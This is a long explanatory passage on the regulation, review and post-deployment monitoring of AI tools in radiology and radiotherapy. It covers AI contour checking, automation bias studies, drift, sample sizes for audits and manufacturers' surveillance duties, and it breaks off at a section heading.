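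The European Union already allows the sale of at least one AI product that helps to draft radiology reports. a2z Radiology AI (2026) announced that an American company, DeepHealth, would offer the product, a2z-Drafter, to European radiology providers. The software looks for 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. It has the CE mark that devices need for sale in the EU and is in Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes. a2z states that the interpreting physician must still review the complete scan independently. The product is neither cleared nor on sale in the United States.

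In the UK, the regulator approves AI tools that count as medical devices, which would presumably include a model that drafts diagnostic reports from images. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the health service expects suppliers of other tools to meet international technical standards and uses its own assessment criteria when it buys them. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, also treats software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, which would cover a model that drafts diagnostic reports.

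### When a note-taking tool becomes a device

An oncologist might use an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the note. Many of these products only transcribe and do not currently need approval from the British regulator. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, some have added functions such as generative summarising and now need approval.

The change from transcripts to summaries matters clinically because a summary leaves out some of what the patient said. If a man whose cancer has spread to his spine mentions new leg weakness halfway through a long conversation about side effects, a summary might omit it. That weakness could mean that a tumour is pressing on his spinal cord, which needs urgent treatment.

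A hospital might not realise that its scribe has become a device if a routine update adds the new function. The College warns that hospitals and clinicians could face legal challenge for using a tool that doesn't comply, and it wants regulators and the health service to review how they handle such changes. In the meantime, a hospital could keep new summarising functions switched off until its governance group has checked whether the product now needs approval.

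## How should a radiation oncologist check AI contours and treatment plans?

In radiotherapy, the AI output that most often needs checking is an outline on a scan. An oncologist can see at a glance whether an outline looks like a bladder, but needs longer to check whether it follows the edge of this patient's bladder. A missed error can affect every treatment session.

### Why a small contour error matters

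A contour error can affect every session of radiotherapy, while an error in the patient's position on one day affects only that session. If the contour stops 4 mm short of the edge of a man's prostate, the same strip of tissue may get too little radiation in all 20 sessions of his treatment. Errors in outlining organs at risk, such as the rectum, also affect the dose. If the outline of the rectum is too small, the planning software may send too much radiation through the part left out. If the outline is too large, the software may reduce the dose to the tumour to protect tissue that doesn't need it.

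Doctors disagree about contours even without AI. The review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes their disagreement over target outlines as the main uncertainty in planning for most tumour sites. Analyses of clinical trials have linked differences in contours to worse side effects and lower survival, according to ASTRO's *RO-ILS Case Study 10*. RO-ILS is an American scheme for clinics to report radiotherapy errors and near misses.

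Planners add a margin of a few millimetres around the target, mainly to allow for movement of patients and their organs. A contour that is 2 mm short may do no harm inside a 7 mm margin, although it uses up some of the allowance for movement. But daily imaging has let centres shrink their margins, and the Royal College of Radiologists warns that they can no longer rely on wide margins to cover contouring errors. The risk is greatest in stereotactic radiotherapy, which delivers a few very large doses to a small area.

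### Choosing and testing the software

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) covers tools from purchase to yearly retesting. It tells departments to find out which scans a tool was trained on. Those scans should match the department's own in type, patient position and contouring rules, and the patients should be similar in age and build.

Contouring rules differ between treatments, which is easy to overlook. In the UK, for example, "heart" means the heart alone in conventional radiotherapy for oesophageal cancer, but includes the pulmonary artery in stereotactic lung radiotherapy. A tool trained on one definition could follow it accurately and still produce the wrong contour for the other treatment.

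The department then tests the tool on its own patients, a step called commissioning. The College asks for at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, preferably including difficult ones, such as very large patients or those with metal implants. The team compares the tool's outlines with expert ones, makes treatment plans from both to see how the dose differs, and times the work. Clinicians also rate the outlines by eye. The department uses the results to write a scope of use, which lists the organs, scan types and patients for which staff may use the tool, and might exclude anyone with an artificial hip.

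Testing a tool on 20 cases should reveal whether it regularly draws an organ badly, but is much less likely to reveal a rare failure. If a tool fails badly in one patient in 50, there is about a 67% chance that none of the 20 cases will show it. The College acknowledges this problem and relies on a clinician's review of each patient to catch such failures.

### What a Dice score hides

Manufacturers and researchers often report a tool's accuracy as a Dice score, which measures how much two outlines overlap:

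Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the volume inside the tool's outline, |B| is the volume inside the expert's, and |A∩B| is the volume inside both. The score is 1 if the outlines are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If each outline contains 100 cm³ and they share 90 cm³, the score is 2 × 90 / 200, or 0.90.

The score does not depend on where the mismatch lies. Suppose a roughly round tumour has a volume of 100 cm³. One tool's outline sits slightly to the left, so it misses a rim about 2 mm thick on the right and includes a similar rim of healthy tissue on the left. Another tool's outline follows most of the edge exactly but misses a 10 cm³ lump of tumour on one side, nearly 3 cm across, and includes the same volume of healthy tissue in a lump beside the tumour. Both tools score 0.90. A 5 mm margin would probably cover the missing rim, but most of the missing lump would lie outside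 it.

The size of the structure also affects the score. An outline that is 1 mm too small all the way round scores about 0.95 for a round structure of 100 cm³, but only 0.68 for one 1 cm across. Using the same pass mark for every organ would be too lenient with large organs or too strict with small ones.

Another measure, the Hausdorff distance, is the largest gap between the two outlines. It would easily distinguish the rim from the lump, but it also increases with harmless differences, such as how far a lung outline follows the smaller airways. The Royal College of Radiologists found no agreed pass marks for any of these measures, so it recommends using several together with a test of the dose. *Comprehensive analysis of different commercial auto-segmentation tools for multi-site OAR contouring*, a conference abstract, found only a moderate correlation between geometric scores and physicians'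 ratings of whether a contour was acceptable.

### Reviewing one patient's contours

The College wants a clinician to review every AI contour, ideally before planning starts. The reviewer should begin with the target and the organs close to it, where an error would do the most harm. She checks each outline on every slice and in three planes: across the body, from the side and from the front. An outline of the gullet can look right on each horizontal slice but end too soon, which is easier to see from the side.

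She also needs to know where the software tends to go wrong. The College's examples include:

| Source of the error | What the reviewer may find |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring tissue looks similar | The outline takes in another structure that contains air, such as the windpipe |
| Organ has no obvious end on the scan | Software outlines only part of the spinal cord or gullet |
| Tumour distorts the anatomy | Outline of the gullet is wrong where a tumour pushes it aside |
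| Metal spoils the image | Errors near a hip replacement or dental work |
| Unusual anatomy | Errors in a horseshoe kidney or after bowel surgery |
| Faulty processing | Missing slices, holes or stray fragments |

AI contours tend to have smooth edges and plausible shapes, which can make their errors hard to see. The College recommends checklists and protected time for review. It also suggests that departments rename each contour after review, have someone else check it, or compare its volume before and after editing. Renaming shows only that someone opened the file, so a second check is better evidence that the contour is right.

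The College says clinicians should edit a contour only if the change would affect the treatment plan. Correcting a slight error in the outline of the spinal cord wastes time if the error is 20 cm from the beams, but the same error could harm the patient if it lies where the dose falls steeply between tumour and cord. A contour that needs heavy editing may be quicker to redraw.

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023) requires a trained healthcare professional to review every AI contour, and edit it where necessary, before anyone uses it for planning. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments and technology, set this condition when it allowed hospitals to use nine products while the manufacturers gathered more evidence, including on contouring errors and harm to patients. It concluded that AI contours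 with this review were probably as good as manual ones and quicker to produce. Contours of small structures, such as the optic nerve and the cochlea in the inner ear, sometimes needed major edits or were unusable. NICE planned to review its advice within three years.

#### Who may approve a contour

The reviewer does not have to be a doctor. In the UK, clinical oncologists usually draw the targets, while dosimetrists and therapeutic radiographers (called radiation therapists in the US) often outline the organs at risk. Under national radiation safety regulations, a department's protocols can let these staff approve AI contours too. The College requires anyone who approves AI contours to be able to draw them by hand, and it suggests that staff contour some patients manually to maintain the skill.

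The College is less clear about who remains responsible. Its guidance says that the professional who approves a contour is ultimately responsible for its use, but also that the clinical oncologist takes ultimate responsibility for every AI contour. The journal version, *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026), gives overall responsibility to the person who approves the contour.

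One way to reconcile the statements is to hold the dosimetrist who approves an outline of the bladder responsible for that outline, and the oncologist responsible for the treatment plan that uses it. A department should settle these responsibilities in writing before it delegates the task. RANZCR's call for a specialist doctor to oversee AI in treatment would allow less delegation.

### What a falling number of edits can show

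A department can measure how much its staff change AI contours. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, did this for 1,255 patients at a London hospital trust. About 40 staff used the software over 18 months. A script compared each AI outline of an organ at risk with the version staff approved.

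The share of outlines that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%. Part of the rise occurred because the department had changed how it outlined the top of the thigh bone, adjusted the software's spinal cord outline and received a better heart model from the manufacturer. With these three organs excluded, the share still rose, from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

Staff explained that they had started to follow the same guidelines as the software, so they disagreed with it less often, and that they had stopped making changes that would not affect treatment. The College recommends leaving out such changes. But Mason and colleagues could not tell whether staff had changed their practice deliberately or because of automation bias, and thought it was probably some of both.

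The share of unedited contours is a poor measure of scrutiny because a careful reviewer and a careless one can both leave a contour alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contours contain an error that matters, and a department leaves 400 contours unedited. Staff could have corrected all 50 errors or left 20 of them among the unedited contours, and the unedited share would be 40% either way. A high rate of editing would not prove that staff were careful either, since they might be smoothing harmless edges. The London audit found a few heart and airway contours that staff had edited incorrectly.

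The figures for individual organs are more useful. Staff left 83% of spinal canal outlines unedited, but only 10% of rectum outlines. If the figure for the rectum suddenly rose to 60% without a software update, the department would have good reason to investigate. The audit also found that, in one two-month period, the software had mistakenly outlined only the lower part of the gullet in 5 of 11 patients. In all the unusual cases that Mason and colleagues describe, staff had corrected the contour or the problem had no clinical effect. This is reassuring about the cases the script picked out, but less so about errors that staff left untouched, because an unedited contour matches the AI version perfectly and does not stand out.

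A department could test whether its staff still catch errors by inserting known mistakes into old scans and asking staff to review them, or by having a second clinician draw a sample of contours without seeing the AI version.

### Do clinicians correct wrong contours?

In the most direct experiment, clinicians corrected only part of the error in the outlines they were given. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, gave 13 physicians in Essen, Germany, scans of patients with bladder cancer. The bladder had changed shape since an earlier scan, and the physicians had to correct a target outline that software had carried over from that scan. Each physician saw the same cases several times over up to three months, with starting outlines from different algorithms, and did not know which algorithm had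 produced each one.

The researchers measured the error that remained after physicians corrected the outlines, in 13 places where two of the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm. The worse starting outline still gave the worse result in 151 of 169 comparisons, whereas full correction would have made the choice of algorithm irrelevant. On average, about 70% of the original error remained, so an outline that started 10 mm off would still be about 7 mm off after correction.

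The physicians usually made larger changes to the worse outlines, so they were not simply accepting what they saw. But they tended to stop too soon, which fits the College's warning about anchoring. The best corrected about 57% of the error, and at least one corrected essentially none. Physicians with more than two years' contouring experience did somewhat better than those with less.

The experiment took place at one hospital and focused on places where the software performed badly, so it does not show how often such errors occur. No group drew the target from scratch. Some of the remaining error may have occurred because the edge of a bladder target is hard to see on these scans, but that would not explain why the starting outline mattered so much.

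*Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) compared edited AI contours with manual ones. Two experienced oncologists contoured the prostate and nearby organs in 15 patients by hand, then edited AI contours of the same patients at least two months later. They agreed with each other much more closely when they edited AI contours, and the Dice score between their prostate contours rose from 0.78 to 0.89. However, for the prostate and rectum, their edited contours were generally no closer to an expert panel's consensus than their manual ones.

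Greater agreement is therefore weak evidence of greater accuracy. Two oncologists who start from the same AI outline may agree because they have both kept its mistakes. Peer review before treatment has the same weakness, unless the reviewer looks at the scan before seeing the contours.

Peer review can also miss errors when no AI is involved. According to an abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026), a second expert review of the TOPGEAR clinical trial found consistent contouring errors even in cases that had passed the trial's quality checks.

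Software could help protect against automation bias by showing the reviewer where a contour is uncertain, as the Royal College of Radiologists suggests. According to an abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), these uncertainty maps made no significant difference to editing times when the contours were already good. That result does not show whether the maps would help a reviewer catch a serious error.

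### What the physician, physicist and therapist each check

Several people check a treatment plan, and each can catch different errors. The physician is best placed to judge whether the contours cover the disease and whether the plan properly balances treating the tumour against sparing healthy organs. The physicist checks that the plan matches the prescription and margins, that the dose calculation is sound and that the machine can deliver it. The therapist confirms the patient's identity and position, and compares images taken on the treatment couch with the plan.

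Contour errors can get past peer review. Cilla, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Near-miss Event in Lung Cancer Radiation Therapy Because of a Random Outlier*, describe a stray piece of target that reviewers missed. The team found it only when they verified the dose before treatment, in time to replan. The researchers warn that automated planning makes such fragments more dangerous. A human planner might question why a beam was aimed at an empty part of the lung, but the software treats every part of the target as tissue to irradiate.

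*Irradiation fortuite à distance du volume cible*, an incident report from France's nuclear safety authority (ASN), describes a patient who received radiation away from the intended target. Someone had clicked in the wrong place while contouring and created a circle 2.7 mm wide. The circle was hard to see, and the team skipped or did not complete some of the checks. Most of the staff were working from home during the Covid-19 pandemic and could not open the machine's software remotely, and the few physicists on site had extra work.

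A human made that error, but AI contours can also contain stray fragments. Software can easily search for targets that are in more than one piece, but the physician would still have to look at each result because some patients have several tumours.

A later check is particularly useful if the checker reviews earlier work as well as their own. ASTRO (2023) praised a medical physicist who noticed incorrect contours while reviewing a scan. By that stage, many physicists might assume the oncologist had already dealt with the contours. Therapists also have to question automated results. In one case study listed in ASTRO's *RO-ILS Education*, a team used automatic image matching and lined up the wrong vertebra for stereotactic treatment.

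These incidents show how errors get through. *Use of automation to eliminate shift errors* cites an analysis of 396 high-priority RO-ILS reports. In 44%, someone had approved a problematic plan, or staff had given or followed the wrong instructions for moving the patient into position. Reporting is voluntary, so the true rate of such errors is unknown.

### Checking a plan that software made

Automated planning software can do both the contouring and the beam design. People still have to tell the software what to do, and a mistake in those instructions can produce a plan that looks good.

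Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested whether physicists would notice these errors. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, which is intended for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. A user enters the prescription, targets and margins, and the software produces the contours and plan. The researchers made plans for 20 patients with prostate cancer and deliberately entered wrong information for five. Two plans had a prescription of 66 gray (the unit of radiation dose) instead of 60. Four plans, including one of those two, had a 3 mm margin on every side instead of the protocol's 4 mm behind the prostate and 6 mm elsewhere.

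Five physicists reviewed all 20 plans. They reportedly caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions, although the detailed results suggest a slightly lower figure. None questioned a correct prescription.

They did much worse with the margins. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three found all four, but they also flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins. A physicist who flags nearly every plan gives the oncologist little help in finding the wrong ones. The researchers then added a note about the margin to the target names in half of the plans, and later added an outline for comparison in the other half. Neither made the reviews more reliable.

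The wrong margins were hard to find partly because the plans met their dose goals. The software had planned the dose for a target that was too small, and the physicists checked it against that same target. The median dose covering 98% of the prostate target was 59.0 gray by that measure, but 56.2 when measured against the correct target, just below the required 57. A plan can also meet its goals when a contour is wrong. When Arjmandi and colleagues made a new plan for each set of contours, every plan met the hospital's criteria, even though the contours differed. The reviewer should therefore check the contours before looking at the dose.

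The physicists did not have the form on which the user had entered the margins, so a clinic that required physicists to compare the plan with the original request might do better. The study was also small, with five physicists from one hospital. Still, its result is a good reason not to rely on a final check to catch a typing error. After the study, the physicists and researchers suggested default margins for each hospital, with a warning whenever a user changed them. They also proposed checklists and software that measures margins automatically. The study did not test these remedies, but a warning at the point of entry would reach the user while she still knows what she meant to type.

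### Same-day adaptive treatment

The team can take hours or days to check a plan in most radiotherapy, but they have only minutes in online adaptive radiotherapy because they revise the plan while the patient lies on the treatment couch.

The patient has a new scan at the start of the session. Software outlines the organs that have moved or changed shape, and a clinician corrects the outlines. The software uses the corrected outlines to adjust the target, which the oncologist also reviews. It then calculates a new plan, which a physician and a physicist must both approve before treatment starts. According to Guberina and colleagues, the adaptive systems that regulators have authorised in the United States and Europe assist clinicians rather than work autonomously.

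A more careful review carries a risk here that it doesn't carry in ordinary planning. The bladder fills while the team works, so a contour that was right at the start may be wrong by the time the beam comes on. But a team that hurries may leave errors in place.

For adaptive radiotherapy, the Royal College of Radiologists asks for the same checks as in initial planning and stresses the need for trained staff. It also says the tool must be trained on images taken on the treatment machine. A department therefore cannot assume that its ordinary contouring software will work on those images. NICE's advice does not cover this use, because its *Information pack for draft guidance considerations* (2023) excludes adaptive systems from the assessment.

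The Essen experiment imitated this kind of treatment and gave physicians an average of ten minutes for each case. To estimate how the remaining errors would affect the dose, the researchers combined the physicians' corrected outlines for one algorithm and examined the parts of the target that still lay outside them. With a 3 mm margin, 23% of these areas would have received too low a dose, compared with 8% with a 7 mm margin. The areas were typically only about 1.4% of the target, but surviving cancer cells in a small area can be enough for a tumour to return.

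Guberina and colleagues conclude that the margin should allow for errors that reviewers fail to correct. This would lose some of the benefit of adapting the plan, which is mainly that a smaller margin spares healthy tissue. Errors that fall in a different place at each session matter less, because the dose partly evens out over the course of treatment, but they add up if the software misses the same side of the bladder every day. After the first week, a department could look for repeated errors by comparing a patient's contours from several sessions, without the time pressure of a patient waiting on the couch.

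## How should a tool be monitored once it is in use?

Reviewing one patient at a time seldom reveals drift, a change in a tool's performance, so a department also has to compare results from many patients over time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* (2026) sets out a four-step method, and American and European radiologists have also made recommendations. The hardest part of monitoring is establishing the correct answers.

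### Why a tool's performance changes

Drift often starts with the images. A new scanner or a change in its settings can produce images unlike those the tool learned from.

The patients can change too. If family doctors refer more people with mild symptoms, a disease may affect 0.5% of the patients instead of 1%. For a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the share of flags that are correct then falls from about 15% to 8%. The tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, but radiologists now see about twice as many false alarms for each real case.

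A tool can become less accurate when the right answer changes. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British paper, lists changes in diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the causes of this drift. If radiologists began ignoring very small lung nodules under a new guideline, a tool trained under the old rules would keep marking them.

A tool's results can change suddenly, although the American College of Radiology defines drift as gradual. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site that upgraded the software on its mammography system. The AI tool's recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of mammograms. The AI tool itself had not changed, but the upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images. The site set a new threshold for the upgraded system, which brought the recall rate back to the expected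 level while keeping sensitivity high.

In the College's other example, the manufacturer updated a tool that counts and measures lung nodules. An audit of both versions on the same scans found different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. This is a particular problem for nodules because radiologists look for growth. If the old version measured a nodule in January and the new version measured it in July, the nodule could appear to have grown when it had not. The radiologist could avoid this by running the new version on both scans.

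### The British guidance

The guidance covers imaging tools in radiology and oncology departments, but not large language models. Under the guidance, each department should name a person who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director.

The first step is an inventory. Since 1 October 2024, British radiation safety regulations have required providers to list the software that helps them interpret images made with ionising radiation. This includes X-rays and CT but not MRI or ultrasound, although the College suggests listing software for those scans too. Each entry must give the company, brand name, current version, year of original installation and year the department installed the current version. It would be better to record the exact date of each update. If a tool's false alarms doubled in March, the year alone would not show whether the update came before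 or after the increase.

The second step is to decide what to watch. The guidance groups this under people, process and product:

| Area | Question | What a department could count |
|---|---|---|
| People | Does everyone use the tool as intended? | How often each group of staff overrides it |
| Process | Does the tool process all the relevant scans and return results promptly? | Scans sent, scans analysed and time to result |
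| Product | Does the tool detect findings accurately? | Misses and false alarms, compared with confirmed diagnoses |

A hypothetical case in the guidance shows why monitoring accuracy alone is not enough. A hospital uses a triage tool to move abnormal head CT scans up the radiologist's list. A child with bleeding inside the skull has a scan, but the tool is not approved for children and does not prioritise it. The radiographer notices the abnormality but assumes that the tool will alert the radiologist, who finds the bleed several hours later. An audit of the tool's accuracy in adults would have missed the problem, which was that the list mixed adults with children and staff did not know the tool's limits. The hospital keeps the tool for adults and moves every child's head CT to the top of the list.

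The invented case illustrates a real risk. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a 2022 warning from its American counterpart about a tool that failed to detect a bleed in a child. It also cites a study that found suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices.

The third step is to collect data. Departments should compare the tool's output with a reference answer, track how often radiologists disagree with it, and look for patterns in its errors. They should also break the results down by scanner and watch for changes in follow-up scans and referrals, because an increase in false alarms may show up there first.

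The last step is to act on the monitoring results. If an error injured a patient, nearly did so, or affected the diagnosis or treatment, the department should report it to the regulator itself, through the Yellow Card scheme or another incident system, instead of leaving this to the vendor. It should also discuss the error at its learning meetings and share its findings with other hospitals, using the College's AI registry to find those with the same tool. However, incident reports alone are a weak form of monitoring. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that staff typically report few incidents involving medical devices.

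### How many cases a department needs

A department needs a large number of scans to estimate a tool's sensitivity, because only patients with the disease count. The margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

where *s* is the sensitivity and *n* is the number of patients with a confirmed diagnosis. If a tool finds 90 of 100 confirmed cases, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way. If 2% of scans show the disease, the department has to collect 5,000 scans to find those 100 cases. At 200 scans a week, this takes 25 weeks.

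| Margin of error | Confirmed cases needed | Scans needed | Time at 200 scans a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 35 | 1,750 | 9 weeks |
| 6 points | about 100 | 5,000 | 25 weeks |
| 3 points | about 385 | 19,250 | 96 weeks |

A department that wanted an earlier warning could check the results every five weeks, when it would have about 20 confirmed cases. A tool with 90% sensitivity should miss about two of them. If the department investigated whenever the tool missed four or more, about 13% of checks would raise a false alarm while sensitivity was still 90%. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, each check would have about a 41% chance of failing to detect the drop.

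Measuring the tool's performance in a subgroup takes even longer. If one patient in ten is a child and the disease is equally common at all ages, the department needs 250 weeks, or nearly five years, to estimate the tool's sensitivity in children to within 6 percentage points.

Researchers face the same difficulty when they look for changes in the images themselves. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that drift was easier to detect with more images. A small hospital may therefore have to choose between checking often and waiting until it has enough images for a more sensitive check.

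A department can monitor some useful signs without confirmed diagnoses. Brady and colleagues suggest that an institution record the characteristics of its images when it accepts a tool, then re-evaluate the tool if they change. A department can also count how many scans the tool flags. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag about 13 of the 200 scans each week, so a jump to 40, like the one at the breast-screening site, would be obvious almost at once. But a flag count is nearly useless for detecting missed disease, because a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would mean only one fewer flag every two or three weeks.

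### When the radiologist's report is the reference answer

The best reference answer is a pathology result or the patient's outcome. These can take months to arrive, and most patients with a clear scan never have a biopsy. Departments therefore often have to compare the tool with the radiologist's report, which Brady and colleagues accept as a surrogate in continuous monitoring. The report is misleading as a surrogate if the radiologist saw the tool's output first.

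Suppose 100 patients have bleeding in the brain, and the tool flags 85 of them. A radiologist who has not seen the output confirms all 85 and finds 12 of the other 15. The reports therefore record 97 bleeds, and the tool's sensitivity appears to be 85 out of 97, or 88%.

Now suppose the radiologist knows that the tool cleared those 15 scans, reads them less carefully, and finds only 6 of the bleeds. The reports then record 91 bleeds, and the tool's apparent sensitivity rises to 93% because the 9 bleeds she missed don't count against it. Its true sensitivity is still 85%. Accepting the tool's false alarms also makes it look more accurate, since each one she accepts is recorded as a real bleed.

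One way round this is to run the tool in shadow mode, in which it analyses scans but clinicians cannot see the results. The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example protocol for a tool that detects a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The department first runs the tool in shadow mode and compares its results with the reports. An expert reviews the disagreements to establish who was right. The department then calculates the enhanced detection rate:

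Pneumothoraces that the report missed but the tool found / all confirmed pneumothoraces

If there were 200 confirmed cases and the tool found 10 that the reports had missed, the rate would be 5%. This is a good estimate of what the tool could add, but it leaves out cases that both the radiologist and the tool missed, because nobody reviews scans where they agree.

The department repeats the audit once clinicians can see the results. The College suggests, for example, that a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% between two audits could prompt a targeted review and closer monitoring. That rise could easily be chance if each audit covered 100 cases (3 disagreements, then 8), but chance would be an unlikely explanation if each covered 500 (15, then 40).

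According to the College, a department that only wants to detect change may not need an expert to establish the right answer in every case, as long as it uses the same method each time. That works if radiologists' habits stay the same. If they come to rely on the tool more, they could disagree with it less often even as it gets worse.

A department can also have radiologists read a random sample of the scans the tool has cleared, without telling them the tool's result. This gives a fairer answer but is slow. With the same 2% disease frequency and 90% sensitivity, about one cleared scan in 470 contains a missed case. At two minutes a scan, a radiologist would need more than 15 hours on average to find one.

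### Override logs, stop rules and a national registry

The American College of Radiology wants practices to monitor tools continuously and produce periodic reports on accuracy, drift, and performance in patient subgroups. The reports should also show whether the right scans are reaching the tool.

Practices should log each time a user accepts, rejects or overrides an output, in a standard format. The log takes little effort to keep and can help staff decide what to investigate. If radiologists override a fracture detector on 5% of X-rays from one machine and 20% from another, someone should examine the second machine's images. The overall override rate is harder to interpret because, as with the London audit of contour edits, a fall may only mean that staff have stopped checking.

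In the parameter, the College also tells practices to decide who has the authority to take a tool offline. It asks them to consider stop rules, set in advance, for three situations involving children: a significant fall in the tool's performance, repeated misrouting of scans, and a persistently high override rate. The College sets no thresholds and gives no equivalent list for adults. A practice could write its own rules, for example that the on-call radiologist may switch off a triage tool if the number of flags triples within a day.

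Switching a tool off can cause harm if staff depend on it. Under the parameter, practices should therefore train users to work without AI during an outage and tell the people affected how long it is expected to last. The radiologists would need another way to find urgent scans if the triage tool stopped sorting the list.

A practice can compare itself with others by joining Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry for AI tools in clinical use. The registry covers 12 tasks, including detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and neck fractures, and measuring breast density. The listed tasks do not include radiotherapy contouring or report drafting. Each site submits the tool's results, the text of the radiologists' reports with identifying details removed, and information about the patients and scanners. According to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a large language model then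 reads each report and answers a question such as whether it describes a brain bleed. The registry calculates how often the tool and the report agree, and compares that rate with national figures and those of similar hospitals.

*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes how a practice would review its agreement rate every month and, if the rate dipped, filter the results by scanner and software version to look for the cause. A reviewer could then open the scan, the report and the AI result side by side for each disagreement.

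The College calls the language model's answers a "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that such models can hallucinate or be overconfident. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework* (Flanders, 2025) used nine language models to read the conclusions of reports on 29,766 head CT scans and assess a triage tool for brain bleeds. The best models had an area under the curve of only 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Better models may reduce this error, but they cannot correct a report that was wrong because the radiologist followed the tool. National comparisons don't solve this, since radiologists at other hospitals may be following the tool too.

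### What the manufacturer has to do

The manufacturer has a separate legal duty of post-market surveillance, which in the UK means running a surveillance system proportionate to the device's risk for as long as the device is in use. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to ask for the surveillance plan or a summary of it, and to ask whether the supplier retests a tool after updates and tells customers about incidents at other hospitals. A hospital that buys its tools through a shared platform should also establish what the platform company monitors and what each tool's manufacturer monitors.

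A manufacturer can combine results from many hospitals, so it can reach 100 confirmed cases much sooner than any one hospital can. But it may not learn what happened to the patients unless the hospitals report back, and it has a commercial interest in a good result.

*AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) sets out the European Society of Radiology's recommendations. Fourteen experts voted on 13 statements, and 12 of the statements reached the required 75% agreement. Under the recommendations, the manufacturer should give users a platform with continuously updated performance data from the day a tool goes live, review the data every 6 to 12 months, and present the results to users. It should also publish the tool's original accuracy, with the margin of error, so that a decline is easier to recognise.

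The society wants hospitals to collect data through a system run by dedicated staff, so that monitoring does not depend on doctors volunteering reports. It also asks hospitals to consider telling referring doctors or patients about a serious problem with a tool.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must report serious incidents and look for trends in less serious ones. The EU's AI Act will add duties for hospitals that use high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the tool, monitor its output and keep its logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

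Six months is a short time for this purpose, because in the example of 200 scans a week it is just long enough to estimate sensitivity once to within 6 points. A hospital that then deleted the logs could compare the next estimate only with the summary figure, and could not go back to find when a decline began.

Cuocolo and colleagues cite a survey in which only 29% of radiologists who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the device regulation and post-market surveillance.

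In the United States, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes updates the manufacturer may later make without a new application. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain these details, but a hospital would have to ask the manufacturer for them.

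### Faults that monitoring has caught

Few hospitals have published what their monitoring found. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) give one of the most detailed accounts of monitoring in *State of the AI*. Their team at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 tools it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Before the team expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of a problem when a radiologist complained that a result was missing.

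The simplest check, a weekly email listing how many times each tool had run, helped reveal that two tools had stopped running. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, stopped because someone had changed the name that the MRI scanner gave to a set of images, so the system no longer recognised them or sent them to the tool. The other, which outlines the prostate and nearby organs for radiotherapy, stopped receiving scans after a change to the hospital's computer systems. The department already had an alternative to this second tool, so the team retired it.

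The team also plots the weekly counts on control charts, which show the normal range based on earlier data. One week, the number of times staff accepted, rejected or sent back results from a body-composition tool was far above this range. A new user had been responding to that tool's results by mistake while looking for results from a kidney-stone tool. The mistake mattered because accepted results can enter the patient's record.

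A tool that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain kept failing, but each failure looked like a separate problem until the team compared the failed scans with the successful ones at the annual review. Most of the failures came from a new type of CT scanner that can produce larger images and thinner slices than the tool could handle. The software processed some of these scans for more than an hour before it failed. Staff then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. The team stopped sending such scans to the tool and began developing a new model.

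All these faults involved tools that had stopped working, scans that went to the wrong place, or a user's mistake. None was a gradual loss of accuracy, so the Mayo results are better evidence for counting runs and failures than for any method of detecting drift. A department without statisticians could copy the weekly email, which would reveal a tool that had stopped but not one that still ran on every scan and missed twice as many cancers as before.

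### What monitoring costs

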